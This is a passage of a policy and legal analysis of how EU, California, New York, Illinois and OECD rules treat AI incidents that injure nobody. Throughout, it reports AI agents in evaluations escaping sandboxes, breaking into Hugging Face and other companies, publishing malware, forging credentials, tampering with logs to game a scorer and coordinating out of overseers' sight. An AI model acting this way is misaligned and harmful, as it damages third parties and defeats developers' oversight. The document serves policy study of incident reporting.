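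The code gives the AI Office another argument against signatories. They commit to tracking and reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which the code expressly says includes development before a model reaches the market. The glossary also treats different versions of a model as one model for risk assessment, so it is hard to separate an internal version from the product on sale. But the chapter uses "model" to mean a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and the Act's definitions prevail. An experimental model unrelated to any product could still fall outside both the code and the Act.

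Even if the Act applies, the reporting deadline depends on what the provider notices. According to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI saw models reaching the open internet from their test environment in late May, and a further alert in June did not stop the evaluation. Without a breach or one of the listed harms, such an escape would be a near miss under the code. The five-day reporting period for the later attack would start only when OpenAI knew or reasonably suspected that its models were involved. A company that monitors its agents badly can therefore have a later deadline than one that monitors them well.

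### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. The Next Web reported that the responsible unit had 36 people, which is a small staff to check what the largest AI companies choose to disclose.

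On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions under Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received them. Requests about the summer's incidents went to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews made the investigation public in October (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the office had first reviewed documents that both companies volunteered and found them insufficient.

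In November, the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* described the later questions. The office asked the companies about every instance in which a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and how they had since changed their risk assessments and security. The Act's panel of independent scientists contributed some of the questions.

The same notice calls the events "loss-of-control incidents". This usage is closer to the code's definition than to the *International AI Safety Report*'s because it covers episodes that people ended, though a news item does not settle a legal definition. The request for every containment breach also goes further than the reporting tiers, since it would include near misses that the companies did not have to report by any deadline.

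OpenAI's filings suggest how uncertain the reporting threshold is. The company told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. It also filed an incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over to exchange messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The takeover happened in the spring, but the Commission would not say when it received the report, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met any deadline. OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, when Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* appeared, though the office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv noted that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

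*Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reported that in October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, called the existing rules adequate for rogue agents. The office's powers may well be adequate, since it got companies to answer questions about tests that the Act arguably doesn't cover. The reporting rules are less convincing, because the scientific panel warned Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported, and the office can send a request only about an incident it has heard of or thinks to ask about. By late November the Commission had announced no finding that OpenAI or Anthropic had broken the Act.

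## California's SB 53 and the attack on Hugging Face

Under EU law, it is uncertain whether OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face, because the main model involved had never reached the market. That question does not arise under California's SB 53. In the text on the legal database CounselStack, a frontier model is one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, whether or not anyone outside the company can use it. In California, it is uncertain whether the law covers a serious break-in that injured nobody.

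### What happened in July 2026

Hugging Face is a platform where companies and researchers share AI models and datasets. In early July OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. It had turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to find out the most they could do. The models ran as agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and OpenAI did not intend the agents to reach the internet or each other.

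OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents found weaknesses in the company's research network, got onto the internet and began looking for the test's answers on other companies' systems. They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for California legislators from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents also got into the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and into an account on another service.

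Greenblatt and two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used an improvised message board to help each other cheat, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were separate runs of a few models, and most of the activity came from an internal research model. Some agents read the board and declined to take part, and one wrote in its reasoning that the break-in was "clearly unethical".

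OpenAI explains the attack as an attempt by the agents to pass the test. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution. In August, it named cheating as a primary cause, along with the agents' reluctance to give up. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. Most agents already had the answer they needed, but some had read online that the test also checked how a model had found its answer, so they kept looking for a way to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, and the attack didn't improve the agents' scores.

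If this is right, the attack was large-scale, goal-directed misbehaviour that did not require the agents to want to harm Hugging Face or be free of OpenAI.

OpenAI had several chances to stop it. Testing continued after the warning signs in May and the alert in June. After an outage on 4 July, the security team rebuilt the affected service, which happened to wipe the message board, and testing resumed. The agents had a new board by 8 July.

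Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and published its first account on 21 July. Its technical report and the outside investigators' report both came out on 26 August.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report an event that fits any one of four descriptions:

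1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or modification or exfiltration of them, if it kills or physically injures someone.
2. Harm resulting from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. Death or bodily injury caused by loss of control of a frontier model.
4. A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

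The first and third don't apply because the attack caused no physical injury, so the state doesn't need to decide whether OpenAI lost control of its models. SB 53 doesn't define loss of control. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, OpenAI's witness John Lindsay would not classify the event. According to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), he said that loss of control has technical and legal meanings, and that the relevant factors included whether a model was pursuing the objective it had been given and whether people could contain it.

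The injury requirement makes the duty to report depend on who the victim is. Suppose the agents had broken into a hospital's server to look for the answers, and the break-in had taken the pharmacy's records offline, so that a patient received the wrong dose and became seriously ill. The models' behavior and OpenAI's security failure would have been the same, but OpenAI would probably have had to report a loss of control within 15 days.

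The second description comes closer to covering the July attack than it first appears. A catastrophic risk must involve a frontier model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The attack involved the last two, but it was too small, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The description is more naturally read as requiring harm on a catastrophic scale, because a risk materialises when the feared thing happens. Arnold and Llerena (2026) also take that view in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an article for the Institute for Law & AI. Someone could still argue that "harm" here means any harm, however small, from an event that carried such a risk.

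### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

Arnold and Llerena consider the fourth description arguable. They wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The agents may have been deceptive or simply used every available means to finish the task.

The evidence of deception is now stronger. Greenblatt reports that agents spent days trying to trick the test's scorer into accepting cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs. According to OpenAI, they also forged administrator credentials on its network. But much of what they did was closer to breaking through controls than to deceiving anyone, and they discussed their plans openly in their written reasoning, which OpenAI could read.

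The deception must also serve to subvert the developer's "controls or monitoring", and it is unclear whether a scorer counts as either. OpenAI has monitors that check a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not turned them on for these evaluations, so there was less monitoring to subvert. It would be odd if a developer could avoid the duty to report by leaving its monitors off. The forged credentials are better evidence of subversion, because restrictions on who can act as an administrator are clearly controls.

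SB 53's exclusion for evaluations applies only to the deception clause, and only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described it too broadly, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That test, ExploitGym, measures skill at attacking software in set tasks. Arnold and Llerena point out that, as far as they know, it was not designed with an attack on a real company in mind.

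They think the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. The attack did limited financial damage and was far from causing mass casualties. Better hacking skills make a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in its abilities.

One could reasonably reply that the statute names unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of control as routes to catastrophe, and the agents demonstrated both. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", evidence that without proper safeguards capable agents can now take dangerous actions that nobody directed. But the law does not supply a baseline for deciding whether risk has "increased". The risk was clearly higher than OpenAI's leaders had believed in June, but the model may have been just as dangerous then, and the attack only revealed it. OpenAI also took the model out of use afterwards, which reduced the risk from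 that model.

So there is a fair but not conclusive case that the deception clause applied. A developer also has to make this judgement quickly. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, a report would have been due by 4 August, three weeks before the findings about the logs were published. Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes the duty to report depend on already having the kind of information that incident reports are supposed to produce.

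### The state's decision

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, appeared at the same hearing on 10 August. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked whether the office's reporting portal had received any reports. Snow didn't give a number. He said the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53. Snow had already told the committee that the state knew of the summer's incidents through voluntary public disclosure.

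Snow did not say in that exchange which of the four descriptions the office had considered. Bauer-Kahan summarised the threshold as death or injury to 50 people or a billion dollars in damage, and the committee's background paper listed incidents resulting in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Both summaries left out deception, the only one of the four descriptions that might have fitted the attack.

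The office appears to have kept its view after the August reports. Its spokesperson told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That describes the law fairly but doesn't explain why this incident fell outside it. Snow's conclusion was defensible on the evidence available on 10 August, but by September there was evidence that agents had tampered with logs, which gave the state good reason to explain its reading of the deception clause.

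The decision concerned only the duty to report. SB 53 separately requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, and the attorney general has since sued OpenAI.

### How the injury requirement entered the law

Two analyses by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection show when the wording changed. The first, *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing on 16 July 2025, describes the bill as it stood on 8 July. The second analysis of *SB 53* (2025), for a hearing on 11 September, describes the 5 September version, which has the same incident definition as the final law.

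| | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Any unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control | Only if it causes death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
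| Deception of the developer | No link to catastrophic risk required | Must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

Loss of control therefore never counted by itself in these two versions, but in the later one financial damage was no longer enough. The legislature also added a harm requirement for model weights. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights today, the developer would not have to report the theft under this clause unless somebody was hurt. Arnold and Llerena list model theft and loss of control among the events that should be reportable even without harm.

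These amendments came late. At the September hearing, Bauer-Kahan said the bill had returned to the committee because it had changed substantially on the Assembly floor after July (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary written when the governor signed the bill, also says the words "death or bodily injury" came from the new amendments.

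The committee said it narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The same package removed independent audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. It also lowered the casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk from 100 to 50, which went against the industry. But the July definition had also counted damage from a "scheme, or course of conduct", while the final one requires a single incident. A model that caused $100 million of damage in each of 20 unconnected attacks would no longer meet the definition.

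The July wording would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. If the escape was a loss of control, Hugging Face would only have had to show damage to its rights in money or property, and it could have cited the cost of investigating and repairing the breach of its production systems. OpenAI could have disputed whether the escape counted as a loss of control, or whether the cost of a clean-up is damage to a right. Without the condition about catastrophic risk, forged credentials and altered logs might also have been enough under the deception clause.

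State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that the incident would also have been covered by SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, so it might have led to more than a report. Nobody can know, however, whether an auditor would have found the weaknesses that the agents found.

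### The case for a high threshold

The Office of Emergency Services must review every critical safety incident report that a developer submits, and the developer may have to write the report while its engineers are still trying to contain the problem. Even after the September amendments, industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days and could be fined up to $1 million for a paperwork error. They also worried that state files on companies' internal models would attract hackers and foreign governments.

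A low threshold could also discourage rigorous tests like OpenAI's. These are good reasons not to require a report whenever a model disobeys an instruction, but they are much weaker for break-ins at other companies. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November announcement from the Governor of California, referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A state office can read dozens of reports, and the required report is short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use. The developer can amend it if more facts emerge.

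The threshold also fits poorly with the committee's stated purpose for reporting, which was to identify potential harms and deal with them before they become catastrophes. If an AI system killed 50 people, the government would hear about it anyway. A report is more valuable when the event was frightening but did little damage, because outsiders may have no other way to learn of it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says the law aims to generate evidence about AI risks to guide later policy. It concludes that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

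One disclosure can lead to others, as happened in the summer of 2026. At the August hearing, Anthropic's witness, Kyla Guru, said OpenAI's announcement had prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test logs. The search found three cases in which Anthropic's models had got into real organisations' systems. Without the announcement, Anthropic might have found them much later or not at all.

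Defenders of the threshold can point out that this disclosure was voluntary. Bauer-Kahan herself thought the companies' public accounts were probably more helpful than anything the state would receive under SB 53. OpenAI's first post did contain far more detail than the four items in a statutory report.

But a company that discloses voluntarily also decides what to leave out. Mission Local reported that the outside investigators agreed not to assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of its security failures or how well it responded. Their access covered only 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May. OpenAI published its account only after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach, which a smaller victim might not have noticed.

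Lowering the threshold alone would therefore not be enough. Arnold and Llerena want reports to cover how the developer detected the incident, how long it took to respond and whether there had been earlier signs. The June alert shows why earlier signs matter. To limit the burden, they suggest a simple notice at first and a full report once the company has dealt with the emergency, with regular summaries for less urgent events. They would base the duty to report on how much the government could learn from an event, for example because it was unexpected or revealed a security failure. That suits the purpose of reporting better than a count of injuries, but a company could easily dispute afterwards whether an event was "unexpected". A specific trigger, such as unauthorised access to somebody else's system, would be easier to enforce.

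### Proposed repairs

OpenAI proposed a trigger of this kind on 21 August. It asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI defined serious incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

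This wording covers the attack on Hugging Face without requiring proof of deception, loss of control or injury. The word "could" might also cover near misses. But the conduct has to threaten confidential information as well as security controls. An agent that shut down a water company's pumps without reading any private files might not qualify, nor might one that took over a public website to exchange messages. An agent that seized control of OpenAI's own network would not qualify unless it also threatened someone else's. OpenAI's definition closely fits the incident the company had just been through, but future incidents may differ.

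The part about models in training is useful because SB 53 already covers unreleased models but defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer could argue that a model halfway through training does not yet qualify. That stage matters because the agents' message board first appeared during a training run in May.

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, and its change of position drew some suspicion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, cites an expert who thought the request might help OpenAI keep its lead, because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for the same safeguards. That concern is a reason to adjust the monitoring duty to a company's size, but it is less persuasive against a duty to report a break-in, which costs little unless one happens. Nathan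 Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who often criticizes OpenAI, welcomed the specific proposal because policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release.

The request came in the last days of California's legislative session. In September Newsom issued an executive order that convened experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws and to study how companies and the state could shut down dangerous models. The order also directed agencies to speed up work on two new laws, one on independent organisations that assess AI systems and one that creates a register of AI auditors.

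The recommendations came out on 18 November and include expanding incident reporting. The state would also set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

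Shutdown powers make early reporting more important, because the state can't order a company to stop a model that it doesn't know is causing trouble. In July, the attack on Hugging Face was over before OpenAI linked it to its own test. Under SB 53's 15-day deadline, even a reportable attack could be over long before the state learned of it. The 24-hour rule for imminent physical danger would not have helped either. For an emergency power to work, companies would have to give faster notice when a model is still active on other people's systems, whatever harm it has done so far.

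From 2027, SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "critical safety incident", so this process will not fix that definition. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If the office stands by its August 2026 decision, it will not have to include the attack on Hugging Face in the first summary.

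## New York, Illinois and the OECD on incidents without injury

In 2025 New York's legislature passed a definition that could have made many near misses reportable, then replaced it with California's wording before the law took effect. Illinois copied the same wording. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a separate category for near misses, but its texts are voluntary.

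### New York's two definitions

The bill that became the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required large developers to report every "safety incident". In an early 2025 version from the New York State Senate, the term covers four kinds of event:

- a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user"
- theft, escape or inadvertent release of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them
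- critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of a frontier model

None of these requires an injury, but the event must also give "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It must result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting with limited human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

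Without the condition about increased risk, the first kind would cover trivial events, such as an assistant correcting the address on a letter when asked only to check the spelling. Arnold and Llerena mention a less innocent case, reported by METR, in which a model that was supposed to update a web app instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. No user asked for that, but it is hard to see it as evidence that 100 deaths had become more likely.

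According to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025), the version of the bill that passed in June 2025 kept the condition and added any "known incidence of critical harm". It would have covered disasters as well as warnings of them. Developers would have had 72 hours to report, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after negotiating amendments that lawmakers introduced the following January, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It replaces "safety incident" with "critical safety incident", which it defines using the same four descriptions as SB 53. Theft of weights and loss of control now count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The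 maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The legislature did better on timing. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely happened. The final law keeps the 72-hour deadline and also requires a report when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Suppose an agent alters a hospital's records and a patient falls ill the same day. The developer can't wait to finish investigating the cause before reporting. If nobody falls ill, there is nothing to report, so the shorter deadline makes no difference.

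The 72 hours run either from the developer's "determination" that an incident has occurred or from when it learns the relevant facts, and the drafting leaves unclear which applies when the dates differ. A company that learns the facts on Monday and makes a formal determination on Friday might argue that it has until the following Monday. That reading would make the reasonable-belief trigger almost pointless, so a court should prefer the earlier date.

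New York could still learn about some near misses. The law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services and lets it consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office might use this power to require notice whenever a model escapes from a test environment. A developer could object that a regulator may not override a threshold the legislature chose, but the power is broadly worded and the new requirement would not change the definition.

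Every three months, normally, large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A summary might mention a break-in during a test if the developer counts testing as internal use and considers the event relevant to catastrophic risk.

### What Illinois changed

Illinois was the third state to pass a frontier AI law and the first to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026, three days before the main phase of the attack on Hugging Face. The act also takes effect on 1 January 2027.

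The Illinois act defines a critical safety incident as California does. A developer must report an incident to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general within 72 hours of having grounds for a reasonable belief that one has occurred. Unlike New York's law, the act provides no alternative starting point for the 72 hours. It also encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving models too small to count as frontier models.

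The duty to report incidents appears to start in 2027, because the act delays the safety framework and the audits until 1 January 2028 but does not delay incident reporting. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), however, lists incident reporting among the duties that begin in 2028.

The audits could indirectly reveal near misses. Each year an outside auditor must check whether a large developer follows its framework, which has to cover "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". An auditor who reads the internal records might find a break-in that the company decided not to report. The auditor's report goes to the state, and the company must publish a redacted copy. But the auditor checks the company's procedures, and a company can follow them and still correctly conclude that a break-in that injured no one is not reportable.

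New York and Illinois both require all frontier developers to report incidents, but the fines for failing to report apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company would not face those fines, even if its model were very capable.

### Incidents and hazards

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards by whether harm occurred. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and certain other legal rights, or to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead" to such harm, and the definition expressly includes near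 misses.

Each category has a more severe version. For example, a death makes an incident serious. A serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a whole community may be an "AI disaster". A serious hazard is one that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or an AI disaster.

An incident doesn't require physical injury. Perset and Aranda count financial and reputational harm to an organisation as harm to property, and recognise that developing a system can cause harm before its release. A break-in during a test can therefore be an incident rather than just a hazard.

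"Hazard" is broader still, covering AI-related risks and even features of a system's design, training or operating context. A badly isolated test environment could be a hazard before any model has escaped from it. This breadth is useful for research, but a hazard would be a poor trigger for a 72-hour deadline, because a risk that has existed since the environment was built has no obvious moment when the 72 hours would start.

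The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident in a report, which countries can adapt to their own law. The OECD presents the framework as a global benchmark that should help governments identify high-risk systems and compare events across sectors. New York and Illinois ask only for the same few basic facts as California.

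No regulator appears to have made either OECD text a binding reporting rule by early December 2026. The New York and Illinois laws don't use the OECD's terms. EU law resembles the OECD's definitions more closely, but the OECD borrowed from the draft AI Act. Perset and Aranda based their definition of an incident partly on the draft and aligned "serious AI incident" with it.

### One break-in under each text

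Suppose in March 2027 a developer tells an agent to attack a practice network. The agent gets out of the test environment, enters a courier company's server and reads some customers' addresses. Staff stop it that evening. Nobody is hurt, and the agent does not try to deceive its developer. The courier company pays a security firm $40,000 to investigate.

| Text | Is a report due? | Words that decide it |
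|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 bill | Probably, within 72 hours | "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" |
| New York's final law | No | "causing death or bodily injury" |
| Illinois law | No | "causing death or bodily injury" |
| OECD definitions | No, but the event is an AI incident | "harm to property" |
| OECD reporting framework | No, but it offers a format for a voluntary report | None, because it creates no duty |

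Under the 2025 bill, the agent acted without a user's request, because the tester asked for an attack on the practice network but not on the courier company. Its escape was arguably also a critical failure of controls. The dispute would be over whether the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm. The state could argue that an unsupervised model did something that would be a crime if a person did it, which is one of the two ways critical harm can occur under the bill. The developer could reply that reading a list of addresses is far less serious than causing 100 deaths. The state has the better argument, because the bill required evidence of increased risk, not a smaller disaster.

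Like California's law, the final New York law and the Illinois law would not require a report of the break-in, because nobody was hurt and the agent did not try to deceive its developer. The EU code, by contrast, might require a signatory to report it within five days as a serious cybersecurity breach.

The OECD's definitions classify the break-in as an incident because the courier company lost money. Calling it a near miss because nobody was injured ignores that loss. Even without the bill for the investigation, the break-in might count as an incident, because reading private addresses might breach a law that protects fundamental rights. It would be only a hazard if it cost nothing and infringed nobody's rights.

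Two proposals in Congress could change these results. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give companies seven days to tell the Department of Commerce about certain dangerous incidents, including models attempting to evade human oversight, according to PYMNTS. An attempt would count even if it caused no harm. But the developer could say that an agent was not trying to evade oversight if it left the test environment openly while staff could read its logs.

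The other proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would override the incident-reporting rules in all three state laws. *Congress moves at tech pace* objects that the bill does not make this override depend on its own federal duties remaining in force. If a court struck down the federal reporting rules, the state rules could stay blocked, and developers might have no reporting duty.

### The value and cost of reporting near misses

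Near misses matter because they are usually more common than the disasters they resemble. Suppose one in 500 escapes from a test environment causes serious harm. If a state received reports only of harm, the first would arrive, on average, after about 500 escapes. With reports of every escape, the state could see the pattern after the first few and ask developers to fix the problem.

Other industries already use reports in this way. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and lists several uses for reports, including preventing repeat incidents, discovering new risks, checking whether safeguards work and helping insurers estimate risk. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue for an AI incident reporting system modelled on those in healthcare and transport.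 They say many of the risks depend on context and may appear only after release, so testing beforehand cannot catch them all.

Another reason is that there may be little time to intervene, and no single company or government sees the whole chain of events. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* therefore proposes that countries alert each other immediately to a few kinds of event, including theft of model weights and loss of control by the developer, before anyone has confirmed harm.

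Aviation also shows that it matters who receives the reports. In the United States, pilots can report near misses confidentially to NASA, which has no power to penalise them. In Illinois, AI incident reports go to the attorney general, the only official who can sue for fines under the act. In New York, the office that receives the reports must consider forwarding them to the state's attorney general. Both states exempt the reports from public records requests, but a developer might still hesitate to describe an embarrassing near miss to a potential opponent in court. Because there are only a handful of large frontier developers, compared with thousands of pilots, even an anonymised account of an unusual incident could identify the company.

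The number of reports could also become a problem, since METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks (cited in Arnold and Llerena). The companies that monitor their models best would file the most reports, so they might look the most dangerous.

Arnold and Llerena suggest several ways to reduce these drawbacks. The law could set a minimum standard for risk assessments, so that companies don't avoid reports by testing less. It could also let companies combine and anonymise their reports, and regulators could stop requiring reports of a type of event once they understood it well. These measures are sensible for routine events, but combined reports would do little to help a courier company whose server an agent had just entered.

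The better design would require developers to report promptly a short list of events that are easy to recognise, such as a model entering someone else's system without permission or copying its weights to an outside server. A body that cannot impose fines would run a voluntary, confidential channel for everything else. This channel would help to find some of the new kinds of failure that a fixed list would miss.

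### Open models and agents

Even a good definition of a near miss would have limited effect if it applied only to the largest developers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) summarises a policy memo that makes this argument about New York. Matias and Zhang want the rules to depend on a system's autonomy, where people use it and which tools it can operate, rather than on the computing power used to train it.

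They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. They also point to the growing use of agents, many of which can browse the web or control a computer. If a small business runs an agent on a modest open model and the agent gets into a supplier's accounts, neither New York nor Illinois requires anyone to report it, because the model falls below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and the business did not develop it.

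The developer of a more powerful open model must report critical safety incidents but may never learn of them, because other people run copies on their own machines. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, from the company that trains a model to those that build and operate agents with it. New York and Illinois widen reporting slightly by letting members of the public, including victims, submit reports. But the public can report only critical safety incidents, so the injury requirement still applies.

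Some of Matias and Zhang's description of the RAISE Act fits the 2025 bill better than the final law. They mention regular audits and conditions under which a developer should not release a model, but the amendments removed both. Their main criticism still applies, because the final law also depends on computing power.

Matias and Zhang also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, can give models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators. They say scientists have no reliable way to minimise this, and there are no agreed standards for reporting or analysing AI incidents. A useful report therefore needs logs and other records that the agent could not alter.

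Extending the duty to everyone who operates an agent would cost far more than covering a few large companies. Meta's agent system, Muse, passed four million users soon after its September launch, and most of them couldn't be expected to recognise a reportable event, let alone investigate it. The companies that host agents are better placed, since they can see what many agents do and can afford to keep records. A duty on hosts would still leave out people who run open models on their own computers, and in those cases the victim may be the first to notice a break-in.

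## Anthropic's classification of its models' break-ins

When a model breaks into someone else's system, usually only its developer has the evidence to explain why. Anthropic gave two different explanations of the same events within six weeks. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three break-ins by Claude models as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. On 9 September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment that added a fourth break-in and called the models' actions misaligned.

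### The four incidents

All four break-ins happened during cybersecurity exercises that an outside firm, Irregular, had built. In each exercise, a model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The instructions did not specify which systems were off limits, and the safeguards that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's released models were switched off.

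Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, a public repository for Python code. Fifteen outside systems ran it before PyPI removed it less than an hour later. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security companies that routinely scan new software. The model used credentials from one of these companies to enter its live database.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' records and deleted an account.

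The test environment shut down an unreleased research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model searched for the machine, broke into an unrelated company's system, and stopped after recognising that the company was real.

The fourth incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic's first search of its test records missed it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to give up, but the command for doing so did not work. The model then entered a third party's machine and read one person's private information. After finding this case, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records and found no others as severe.

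Anthropic ranked the incidents differently in its two accounts. In July it said the Opus 4.7 case had the most serious impact. In September it was most worried about Mythos 5, because of how that model had reasoned and behaved. Which incident ranks first depends on whether the definition is based on harm or on the model's motives.

### From operational failure to misalignment

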